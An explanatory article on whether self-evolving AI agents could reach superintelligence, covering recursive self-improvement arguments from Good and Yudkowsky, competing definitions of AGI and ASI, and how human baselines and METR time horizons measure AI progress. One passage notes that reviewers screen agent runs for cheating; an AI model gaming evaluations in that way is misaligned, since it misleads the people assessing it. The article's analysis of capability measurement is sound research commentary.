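# Can self-evolving AI agents reach artificial superintelligence, and what would "beyond human level" mean?

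## What is the claim that self-evolving agents lead to superintelligence?

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that outperforms people on virtually all cognitive tasks. It does not exist today, and researchers disagree about whether and how anyone could build it. One proposed route is self-evolving agents, which are AI systems that make lasting changes to themselves, based on their own experience, to perform better later. If such a system keeps improving, the reasoning goes, it will eventually surpass the people who built it. The idea goes back to the 1960s but became a practical research programme only in the 2020s, when language models grew capable enough to write code, operate software and make some use of their own failures.

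### Models, agents and benchmarks

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. It uses a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic operations whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training program sets the weights by feeding the network text from a very large collection, comparing its prediction at each point with the word or word fragment that actually came next, and shifting the weights slightly to make that word or fragment more probable. This process reduces the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the correct word or fragment. The weights come to encode grammar, facts and methods of proof, without anyone writing them in by hand, because they help with prediction.

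Reinforcement learning, a further kind of training, usually follows. The model attempts a task, a scoring rule rates the attempt, and the training program adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score can come from human raters or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests or a calculation ends in the right number. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credits training on automatic checks with several of the past year's gains, particularly in programming and mathematics. The method works best where a machine can check the answer, and this restriction is important for claims about superintelligence.

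An ordinary language model is static in the sense that developers normally freeze its weights once training ends, and conversations don't change them. The model can use the text it is given, called its context, but nothing carries over to the next conversation unless another program stores it.

An agent is a model placed in a loop in which it takes actions, uses tools and sees the results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) briefly defines agents as "systems that can act in the world with limited human oversight". If a user wants a faulty program repaired, a model on its own can only suggest a correction, while an agent can open the files, make the change, run the tests, read the error message and try again. The code around the model that makes this possible is called the harness. It supplies the instructions, tools and memory, and sets the order of work.

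Researchers compare such systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. SWE-bench, for instance, consists of real problem reports from software projects, and in WebArena agents carry out errands on working websites. A benchmark score is direct evidence of how well a system does the tasks in the set, but it is harder to tell how much the score implies about other work.

### From static models to self-evolving agents

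*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) is the most explicit recent statement of the thesis, and its subtitle includes the words "on path to artificial super intelligence". The 27 researchers, from Princeton, Tsinghua and other institutions, first posted the survey in July 2025, revised it in January 2026, and then published it in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*.

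A language model cannot adjust its weights when a task is unfamiliar or the facts in a field change. Gao and colleagues call this a "critical bottleneck" now that people use such models in open-ended settings. They argue that letting the model look things up does not remove the bottleneck, because an agent has to adapt its reasoning and actions as well as its knowledge. They therefore want researchers to move from enlarging static models to building agents that learn continuously from data, interactions and experience.

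The paper's opening figure shows four stages of increasing intelligence and adaptivity: language models, agents, self-evolving agents and ASI. Agents can act, which language models alone cannot, and self-evolving agents are also permanently changed by their experience. The step to ASI adds no comparable new ability. It rests on the expectation that self-evolving agents will match or exceed people across many tasks if they improve for long enough and over a wide enough range.

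An agent can also make lasting changes to its stored memories, its tools or its harness, and these alone can make a visible difference, even if the model's weights stay the same. In a comparison that Gao and colleagues compiled, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, completed 40.4% of WebArena tasks when it worked from written reflections on its earlier attempts and 48.0% with a different method of collecting and reusing experience. They caution that the conditions behind such figures only partly match, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the comparison still illustrates how much performance can depend on what surrounds a model.

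Gao and colleagues are more cautious about ASI than their subtitle suggests. Their figure caption calls ASI "hypothetical", and they describe fully autonomous evolution as "an aspirational goal". Most of the survey classifies existing methods by what changes in the agent, when it changes and how. The conclusion of the revised version discusses unsolved problems, such as agents losing old skills when they learn new ones, and does not mention ASI. The survey gives good reasons for wanting adaptive agents but little argument that they become superintelligent.

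*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Alibaba among the companies that invest heavily in self-evolving systems. The argument that the survey leaves out appears in older literature.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine and Yudkowsky's seed AI

The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concludes that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided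 that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Vernor Vinge later quoted this argument, the best-known passage of the paper, in the essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Good expected that the first such machine would probably contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" and thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

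That forecast failed, but the argument does not depend on it. One weakness of the argument is that Good starts with a machine that already surpasses everyone, which leaves open how a system worse than its designers could get that far. The thesis about self-evolving agents is in part an attempt to fill this gap, since the agents begin below the level of human engineers and are supposed to improve from there.

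Eliezer Yudkowsky gave an early account of such a climb in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), written at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. He used the term "seed AI" for an AI designed for self-understanding, self-modification and recursive self-improvement. In recursive self-improvement, AI helps to make better AI, which then helps to make still better AI.

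Yudkowsky distinguishes the improver, the part of a process that proposes changes, from the material it works on. He calls a process weakly self-improving if the improver stays roughly constant. Human culture is an example. Each discovery makes further discoveries easier, and knowledge has grown at an accelerating pace, but the brains making the discoveries have stayed roughly the same. In a strongly self-improving process, the gains also improve the improver, which then works more intelligently.

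Yudkowsky expected an early seed AI to be weak, so its programmers would do nearly all of the improving. A first improvement might allow a second but not a third. Yudkowsky wrote that recursive self-improvement is "not a cheap way to achieve AI", since it can begin in earnest only once the AI is already considerably intelligent.

The seed AI of 2002 was meant to understand its own design, but current agents run on language models, whose abilities sit in billions of weights that neither people nor the model can read like ordinary code. The AI Alignment Forum wiki's entry *Recursive Self-Improvement* still includes the older expectation that neural networks would find it harder to improve themselves than systems built for the purpose. Agents avoid part of this difficulty because their instructions, memories and harness code are text, which a language model can read and rewrite.

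The other gap in Good's argument is that it doesn't establish how much better each new machine will be than the one that designed it. The philosopher David Chalmers called the missing premise the "proportionality thesis", which holds that a given increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems the designer can build. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) illustrates why this matters with a nuclear pile, where the outcome depends on how many new neutrons each neutron leads to on average. If every gain in ability leads to a further gain half as large, the gains add up to twice the first one (1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2) and the process dies out, but if every gain leads to another at least as large, the total grows without limit. Good assumes the second case when he writes "unquestionably", while Yudkowsky treats it as an open question that depends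 on how hard it is to improve methods of thinking.

### Four claims in one

The thesis that self-evolving agents lead to ASI therefore combines several claims, and evidence for one of them need not be evidence for the others:

1. Agents can improve themselves, at least at the tasks they practise.
2. The gains carry over to new tasks.
3. The improvement feeds on itself, because a better agent is also a better improver.
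4. The result exceeds people across the board.

WebRL, which Gao and colleagues cite as a success, shows that an agent can improve itself substantially and still be far from superintelligence. It trains an agent to carry out tasks on websites. When the agent fails at a task, WebRL uses the failure to generate new practice tasks, then adjusts the agent's weights through reinforcement learning. This raised the success rate of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from 4.8% to 42.4% on the WebArena-Lite benchmark.

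But the agent was both trained and tested on website errands, so the score doesn't show whether it also became better at other work, such as accounting or chemistry. Improving the agent also didn't improve the process that trained it. In the survey's classification, WebRL changes only the model's weights, while the method for generating tasks and the training algorithm stay as people wrote them. The result doesn't show performance beyond human level either, since the trained agent still failed more than half of the tasks in a single line of work.

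Gao and colleagues acknowledge that agents optimised for particular tasks struggle to transfer what they have learned to unfamiliar environments. They also found no benchmark that tracks whether an agent keeps its broader abilities as it specialises, so there is little evidence either way.

In July 2026, Zhang and colleagues judged that virtually all current self-evolving agents get better at their tasks within a fixed framework, and that no deployed system has convincingly improved its own capacity to improve. Most of the improvement loops they reviewed levelled off quickly, some after a few rounds. Later systems might do better. J. S. Hall makes a logical point that does not depend on the state of the technology. If people can build an AI equal to themselves, that AI could build another at the same level, but it does not follow that either the AI or its makers could keep improving without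 limit.

It also matters what counts as the system that improves. An agent that rewrites its own memory is self-evolving, even if this leads to no further changes. A model that writes code that engineers use to train its successor is contributing to recursive self-improvement, although the model itself does not change. Salvaggio asks what the "self" in the phrase refers to, given that an improvement loop needs some signal of success and current models cannot generate equally good signals for every part of their own workings. People who supply that signal remain part of the system that does the improving.

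Not all four claims have to be true for an agent to surpass people. Improvement that never accelerates could still be enough, provided that it continues long enough and does not level off. An agent might also keep getting better at improving itself but remain narrow. Salvaggio emphasizes this possibility, arguing that programming is a task with checkable answers and that better results on such tasks do not establish progress in the other abilities that sustained self-improvement would require. Someone who accepts that the improvement compounds therefore still needs a separate argument that it is broad.

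## Better than which people, at what, and by how much?

Gao and colleagues describe superintelligence in two slightly different ways in the January 2026 version of their survey. The abstract refers to agents that perform "beyond human-level intelligence", while the introduction refers to agents that perform "at or above" that level. An agent that did everything exactly as well as a person would fit only the second description.

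The difference affects how much the thesis has to explain. An agent at human level could take over work from the engineers who improve it, which might speed up its development. But it wouldn't show that agents can surpass the people who built them, since, as Hall pointed out, an AI that equals its makers might go no further. Even "beyond" covers everything from a slight lead to an overwhelming one. The survey's formal definitions don't settle the matter, because they treat self-evolution as a search for the strategy that maximises an agent's total score over a sequence of tasks, and the formula doesn't include human performance.

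The phrase "better than the average human" also leaves open which people, which tasks, and what access and effort each side gets, as Aguilera Briones (2026) notes in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*. Aguilera Briones took the claim that current AI is already generally intelligent because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and checked it against several families of definitions using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim held under definitions based on task performance and failed under three other kinds, and there wasn't enough evidence to judge it under definitions based on economic value. One person did all the scoring, so the individual verdicts are open to dispute, but they illustrate how the same system can pass or fail on the same evidence, depending on the definition.

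### The main definitions

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) commonly means AI at about the level of a typical person on most cognitive tasks. Some definitions require more. OpenAI's charter reserves the term for highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Hendrycks and colleagues, whose proposal Aguilera Briones summarises, use a psychological theory of human abilities and take a well-educated adult as the standard. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay that argues against building such systems, describes "full" AGI as doing roughly all human intellectual tasks at or beyond expert level without help, which is already close to what other writers call superintelligence.

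The best-known definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, quote his tentative 2014 definition of a superintelligence as something that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in nearly every field that matters. The definition doesn't specify how the system works, whether it is conscious, or how large a margin counts as "greatly". Bostrom also allowed for domain-specific superintelligence, which far surpasses people in one area and is useless outside it. Erler and Müller give the chess computer Deep Blue as an example.

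*Position*, a Google DeepMind paper on levels of AGI (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), uses percentiles to compare AI systems with people. A system is "Competent" if it reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" at the 90th and "Exceptional" at the 99th. It is "Superhuman" if it outperforms 100% of humans. The paper compares systems only with people who have the relevant skill, so a system's written English is compared only with that of fluent, literate adults. The paper rates breadth separately. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, counts as superhuman but narrow, while artificial superintelligence has to be superhuman across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

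A general system qualifies for a level by reaching it on "most" cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues don't specify what share counts as "most", but they expect it to be very high and probably below 100%, since people are generally intelligent without being good at everything. They suggest that "Competent" AGI fits most earlier ideas of AGI and that OpenAI's definition is closer to "Exceptional".

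A system that narrowly beats the best person in the world and one that beats that person by an enormous margin both outperform 100% of humans, so forecasters who want to tell them apart need a margin rather than a percentile. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, defines ASI as "vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task". Its successor, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), relaxes "every" to "virtually all" and requires the gap between an ASI and the best humans to be twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. The model uses a separate term, "top-human-expert-dominating AI", for a system that only matches the top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

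This rule depends heavily on the scale. Suppose a median professional needs eight hours for a task and the best person needs two. The gap in hours is six, so the AI would have to be twelve hours faster than the best person, which is impossible because the best person takes only two. If we use ratios instead, the best person is four times as fast as the median. Two further steps of that size make the AI sixteen times as fast as the best person, so it finishes in seven and a half minutes. Ratios make sense here, but many abilities, such as scientific judgement, have no natural unit like time.

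Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) set a much higher bar in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*. They place AGI at roughly the level of the median human and ASI above large groups of experts, on virtually all tasks of human interest. They imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years, with the technology and knowledge available in 2010. A group of 20,000 would put in 200,000 years of work. An ASI would have to outperform such groups reliably, and do so perhaps ten or more times faster.

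Shane Legg co-wrote both Google DeepMind papers, so the difference between outperforming every individual and outperforming an entire research field doesn't come from a disagreement between schools of thought.

### A worked example

Suppose researchers give an AI system and people the same tests in five areas, each scored from 0 to 100. The numbers below are fictional. The "best individual" column shows the top human score in each area, so the scores may come from five different people.

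| Area | AI system | Median person | Expert | Best individual | Large expert group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 97 | 20 | 75 | 90 | 95 |
| Programming | 93 | 5 | 70 | 90 | 96 |
| Medical diagnosis | 88 | 15 | 80 | 92 | 95 |
| Running a year-long project | 60 | 30 | 65 | 85 | 97 |
| Learning an unfamiliar job | 35 | 50 | 70 | 88 | 90 |
| **Average** | **74.6** | **24** | **72** | **89** | **94.6** |
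| **Areas where the AI scores higher** | | **4 of 5** | **3 of 5** | **2 of 5** | **1 of 5** |

If "most tasks" means more than half, this system surpasses a median person and an expert. It falls short of the best individuals and the large group, so it isn't an ASI by either Google DeepMind definition. If the rule is "virtually all tasks", it meets none of the standards in the table, because even a median person is better at learning an unfamiliar job. In mathematics alone it surpasses everyone, including the large group, which might make it a domain-specific superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

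The choice of comparison group also matters below the top. The median person scores 5 in programming because most people can't program, whereas a median programmer might score 50. Genewein and colleagues equate their "median human-level" AGI with the "Competent" level of Morris and colleagues, but the median human and the median skilled adult can perform very differently on specialist work.

The expert column is harder to match than it looks, because no single person would achieve all five of its scores. A good mathematician is rarely also a good diagnostician. A system that equalled the relevant expert in every field would have broader expertise than any individual, even though it wouldn't outperform those experts in their own fields. Genewein and colleagues accept that such a system would arguably be a form of superintelligence, somewhere between their AGI and their ASI.

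An average can hide weak areas. The system's average of 74.6 beats the experts' 72, although it trails them in two areas and has only half their score in one of them. To limit this effect, Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, uses a geometric mean, which for five equally weighted scores is the fifth root of their product. The system then gets 69.9 and the experts 71.8, so the order reverses. A zero in any area would make the whole result zero. Chojecki also caps the score on each of ten abilities at a reference level, such as that of an expert team, so that a surplus in one can't make up for a deficit in another. But the cap also removes information about how far a system exceeds that level, which is needed to assess a claim about superintelligence.

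The weakest area in the example, learning unfamiliar work, would be the most damaging to the thesis about self-evolving agents. An agent that is poor at this may stop improving long before it becomes good at everything, however good it is at mathematics. Morris and colleagues treat the ability to learn new skills as a precondition for generality, and suggest that acquiring it may speed up progress to the next level.

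### Better tools and many copies

Human performance improves with better tools and knowledge. An engineer can do more with a computer than with a slide rule, and textbooks let students learn in a few years what earlier generations took centuries to work out. Genewein and colleagues call the human threshold a moving target for this reason, and they fix the experts' technology at 2010. Otherwise, in the extreme case, people could match an ASI on any task by first building an ASI and then giving it the task.

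Comparing AI with people who use the tools of a fixed date keeps the standard constant, but a system could meet that standard and still not outperform people who use the best tools available now, including other AI systems. The right comparison depends on the decision being made. To judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough, for example, Morris and colleagues would compare it with a driver who has modern safety aids, because that driver is the realistic alternative. Someone who wants to know what an AI could do without people would have less reason to compare it with people who use AI tools.

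Genewein and colleagues also consider a definition that needs no fixed date. A system would be an ASI if it performed virtually the same alone as with a large group of people. They call this "human obsolescence" and decide against it because it could set a much higher bar than their own definition if people with AI tools can keep contributing far into the superhuman range. They also think the name is misleading, since getting results that people find worthwhile from an ASI would still require people.

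Their preferred standard can't be tested directly, however. Nobody can gather tens of thousands of experts, take away every technology newer than 2010 and set them to work for ten years on each of many problems, so any verdict would be an estimate. The achievements of real research fields between 2010 and 2020 could serve as a rough guide, but those fields spread their efforts over many problems and did not coordinate especially well.

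A company can run the same model millions of times in parallel, and Genewein and colleagues count such a collective as one system. Comparing that system with one person would make it look superhuman at any job that workers can divide among themselves. Genewein and colleagues set the bar at large groups partly to avoid deciding where an individual AI ends and a collective begins. *Keep the Future Human* similarly describes superintelligence as capable of feats that no human "or even collection of humans" can perform. The minimum it describes is many AIs, each much more capable than the top human expert, working at 100 times human speed and coordinating extremely well.

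Running more copies of an agent helps more with some kinds of work than with others. Ten thousand competent programming agents can repair ten thousand unrelated faults at the same time, but they may all fail to find a proof that depends on an idea none of them has. Genewein and colleagues note that running more instances of a model does not make each one more intelligent, although an organisation of them might be far more capable than any single instance.

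AI 2027 includes speed and cost in some of its milestones. Its "superhuman coder" can do the job of the best human coder on AI research tasks, but faster, and cheaply enough to run in many copies. Copying is especially relevant to agents that learn from experience, because an agent's owner can copy its changed weights or memory exactly, whereas a person who masters a trade has to teach it to others. A modest gain in one agent could therefore have a large effect across many copies.

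### A measure without people

All of these bars refer to human performance. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to define intelligence in a way that doesn't. They compared many existing definitions, mostly by psychologists, and distilled them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned the sentence into a formula:

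Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), with the sum running over all environments μ in the set E.

- **π** is the agent, in the broad sense of anything that acts. Formally it is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, based on everything that has happened so far. It can be a program or a person pressing buttons.
- **μ** is an environment, such as a game, a puzzle or a job. It is a rule that gives the probability of what the agent observes next and how much reward it receives.
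- **E** is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, a number between 0 and 1.
- **K(μ)** is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- **Υ(π)** is the agent's universal intelligence, the weighted total of its expected rewards.

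The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every additional bit of complexity, so an environment that takes 5 bits to describe has a weight of 1/32, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. A specialist that earns a reward of 0.9 in a single 20-bit environment and nothing elsewhere scores about 0.0000009. A mediocre learner that earns only 0.1 in a single 5-bit environment scores about 0.003, more than 3,000 times as much. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a very simple program that keeps a table of which actions have paid off. The program can exploit trivial patterns outside chess, but Deep Blue can't, despite being superb at chess.

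The environments can't all be weighted equally, because E is infinite and the weights have to add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the data is preferable. They point out that intelligence tests rely on it too. Most people continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula also fits the four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects this appeal to simplicity. The dispute matters because the weights largely determine how agents rank.

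None of the formula's symbols refers to people, so "superhuman" just means scoring higher than a person. Legg and Hutter do not assume that people would score well. Much of the human brain specialises in handling human senses, and they consider it possible that some learning algorithms are not far behind people. The highest possible score belongs to a theoretical agent called AIXI, which considers every computable environment it might be in and picks the action with the highest expected future reward. Genewein and colleagues, who include both Legg and Hutter, place AGI and ASI on a continuum with AIXI at the top and see no natural boundary between AGI and ASI.

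However, nobody can calculate the score. Finding *K* requires proving that no shorter program describes the environment, which requires knowing which of the shorter programs ever finish running. Alan Turing proved that no general method can determine this. A search can find shorter descriptions without ever confirming that it has found the shortest. Legg and Veness (2011) worked on a practical approximation in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and acknowledged that building a test from the definition is not straightforward.

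Approximations face another problem, because *K* depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes the complexity of any environment by at most a fixed number of bits, which theorists often treat as negligible. But ten extra bits reduce an environment's weight by a factor of about a thousand, so the choice can matter in a real test. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge this and mention the criticism that average performance over all computable worlds may not be the relevant measure in our world. They discuss one remedy, limiting the set to tasks of "current and future human interest". This would make the measure more relevant, but the definition would then depend on people, which it was meant to avoid.

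### Is human level the right yardstick?

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that the field should stop using human level as its reference point. They hold that people only seem to have general intelligence because they judge generality by the tasks that matter to them. Evolution made humans good at things like moving around and understanding a scene, but not at chess. Many regard Magnus Carlsen as the greatest player in history, but programs on ordinary computers now play far better, so he is good at chess only by human standards.

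Goldfeder and colleagues propose a different goal, which they call superhuman adaptable intelligence. Such a system could learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and to do useful tasks that people can't. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills. The idea is close to François Chollet's view of intelligence as efficiency in learning skills, except that Chollet wants to benchmark progress against people.

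Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that an earlier version of the argument confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, the brain is general because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited amounts of all three and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both claims can be true, because the first is about an idealised brain and the second is about actual ones, but we can't infer from either whether a machine could surpass actual people.

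One argument against the older definitions is weaker. Goldfeder and colleagues call the Legg–Hutter definition unfeasible because no system with finite resources can do well in every environment. They rely on the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no algorithm works best for every problem. But the theorem's best-known form treats all possible problems as equally likely, while the Legg–Hutter formula gives simple environments far more weight. The formula can also rank systems that score far below its maximum, so it is useful even if no system can reach that maximum.

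The objection to human level is stronger against using people as the model of general intelligence than against using them as a threshold. Goldfeder and colleagues' own definition includes a human threshold, since it requires a system to be able to exceed humans at any task humans can do. They also limit the tasks outside the human range to those with "utility", a term they leave others to define. Learning speed is a valuable additional measure, particularly for agents that are supposed to improve through experience, but a fast learner could still level off below the best people.

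There are also practical reasons to keep the comparison. Morris and colleagues want tests to use real tasks that people value, including for social or artistic reasons, because these are a better guide to an AI's effects than scores that are merely easy to automate. They also link their levels to different risks. Job losses become a serious concern around the "Expert" level, as industries reach the point where machines can replace human labour. We can only judge whether that point has come by comparing machines with the people who do the work now.

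Recursive self-improvement also depends on a human comparison. It depends first on whether an AI can do the work of a small and unusual group, the researchers who would otherwise improve it. The AI Futures Project has a separate milestone for this, the "superhuman AI researcher", which can fully automate AI research and development. Such a system might still be worse than the median person at other work. It would then fall far short of every definition of ASI, but it could go on to build ASI.

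Goldfeder and colleagues accept that comparisons with humans are useful in early development, but they become less informative near the top of the scale, where few or no people remain to compare with. Current comparisons also need improvement. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) finds that existing efforts neither cover all the important aspects of human cognition nor include robust comparisons with human performance, and it proposes comparing AI with people across all of those aspects.

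## How is human-level performance measured, and where does AI stand?

A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks under stated conditions. To make one, researchers decide which people to recruit and how many, how long participants may take, which tools they may use and how to pay them. Any of these choices can change the result. For example, participants have little reason to hurry if they are paid by the hour and a reason to guess if they are paid per answer.

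Whether an agent performs above human level can depend on which people it is compared with. Suppose an agent repairs a fault in a large program in one hour. A contractor who has never seen the program needs three hours, mostly to read the code, while one of the program's regular developers needs twenty minutes. Both are professional programmers, but the agent is three times as fast as the contractor and a third as fast as the developer.

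### Missing and fragile baselines

Many benchmarks have no human baseline. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited 101 reports introducing benchmarks that test AI models on questions about images. They found no human baseline in 52 of the reports, and another 28 give a human score without the number of people tested. Only one report mentions a time limit for participants, and only one gives the screen resolution.

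Kang and colleagues then measured how much such details matter. They recruited a hundred people online to answer questions from a pool of 960, which were drawn from ten benchmarks and reduced to two answer options each. In the hardest condition, participants saw the image for 80 milliseconds, about long enough to take in the gist of a scene, and read the question afterwards. In the easiest, they read the question first and looked at the image for as long as they liked. Accuracy was 66.9% in the hardest condition and 81.0% in the easiest. Of the 20 AI models tested on the same questions, 13 beat the people who had only a glimpse, and 6 beat the people who had time to look.

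The second comparison is fairer, because a model normally receives the question together with the image, but it may still underrate people. One of the ten benchmarks, V\*, contains questions about small details in large images. Its published human score is 98.95%, but participants in the new experiment never got above 60.6%, which is not much better than guessing between two options. They could not zoom in on their fixed-size screen, so some of the details were probably too small to see. Whether a model that scored 80% would be well above or well below people therefore depends on which baseline is used. Kang and colleagues point out that the original human scores were only meant to show that the tasks were solvable. Showing this takes much less care than supporting a claim that a model is superhuman.

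Baselines are also patchy in safety testing. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities, recommends that developers state how many people took the human test, how they were recruited, their qualifications and the resources they could use. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with this standard. The developers gave many of the recommended details inconsistently, and a few were missing from all three reports.

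The conditions under which the AI is tested matter just as much. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announces a model released in September 2026, reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of abstract grid puzzles. According to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026), the foundation that runs the benchmark recorded that score with an adapter for the provider's system, but only 62.7% with its own standard harness. If the human score were fixed anywhere between those two numbers, the setup would determine whether the model counted as superhuman or subhuman.

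### The time horizon

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, uses human baselines to measure how difficult a task is. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's best-known measure, the time horizon. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time skilled people need for the task. Its advantage over most benchmark scores is that it expresses an AI's ability in hours and minutes of human work.

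METR first times people as they complete tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents and have to finish as quickly as possible. METR then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. For example, if three people succeed in one, two and four hours, the task counts as a two-hour task.

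These timings are based on less data than the chart suggests. According to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a typical task has about four human attempts, and for 29% of the tasks METR had no usable timings and relied on an expert's estimate.

Next, an AI agent attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results. Reviewers look through suspicious runs for cheating. METR then fits a curve that relates the agent's success to the length of the tasks:

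ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂(*t*)

Here *t* is the time people need and *p* is the agent's chance of success. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, so it is zero when success and failure are equally likely. A larger α means a more capable agent, and a larger β means that its chance of success falls more steeply as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the value of *t* at which *p* = 0.5, and the 80% horizon is the value at which *p* = 0.8.

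GPT-5, a 2025 model, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, but its 80% horizon was only 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). Raising its odds of success from 1:1 (50%) to 4:1 (80%) therefore required tasks about five and a half times shorter. These two points imply that each doubling of task length divided its odds by about 1.8. On the same curve, it would succeed at about a quarter of eight-hour tasks. Someone who needs dependable work is therefore better served by the 80% horizon, or by a stricter one that METR doesn't report because measuring it would take many more tasks.

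A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could divide them up. METR wants tasks that can't easily be divided, so running many copies of an agent doesn't automatically lengthen its horizon.

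### The latest horizons

Kwa and colleagues found in 2025 that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. OpenAI's o3 had reached about 110 minutes by then. Models soon improved faster than forecast and became too capable for the tasks used to test them. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who later joined METR, expected the longest horizon to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) conceded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecast already looked much too conservative.

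But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. To find the point where an agent fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the agent fails, and it was running out of them. METR (2026) had enlarged its task set to 228 that January, but only 31 of the tasks took people eight hours or longer. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested in March 2026, scored at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55. METR warned that the task set could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. In June, METR (2026) gave the next Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit to its abilities.

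METR published a new task set on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months. However, most of the human times in METR's new set are estimates, because it is expensive to have several professionals spend weeks on one test task. The comparison with humans therefore becomes less reliable as AI completes longer tasks.

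Possible errors in the human times make any model's exact time horizon less certain than the overall trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with this uncertainty included. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 16-hour horizon could become anything from 7 to 37 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that scales all the horizons equally doesn't affect their growth rate.

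Two other biases affect the horizons in opposite ways. METR leaves out failed human attempts, which makes the tasks look easier than they are. Counting those attempts raised the horizons by 28–47% in ErnestScribbler's analysis. But METR's contractors start each task with little background, and METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. It says their times probably overestimate how long an expert would need. An agent with a horizon of one working week therefore can't necessarily replace a week of work by someone who knows the project.

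The time a task takes humans is also an imperfect guide to how difficult it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian fitted a more flexible curve to METR's earlier data and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Advancing from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than advancing from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

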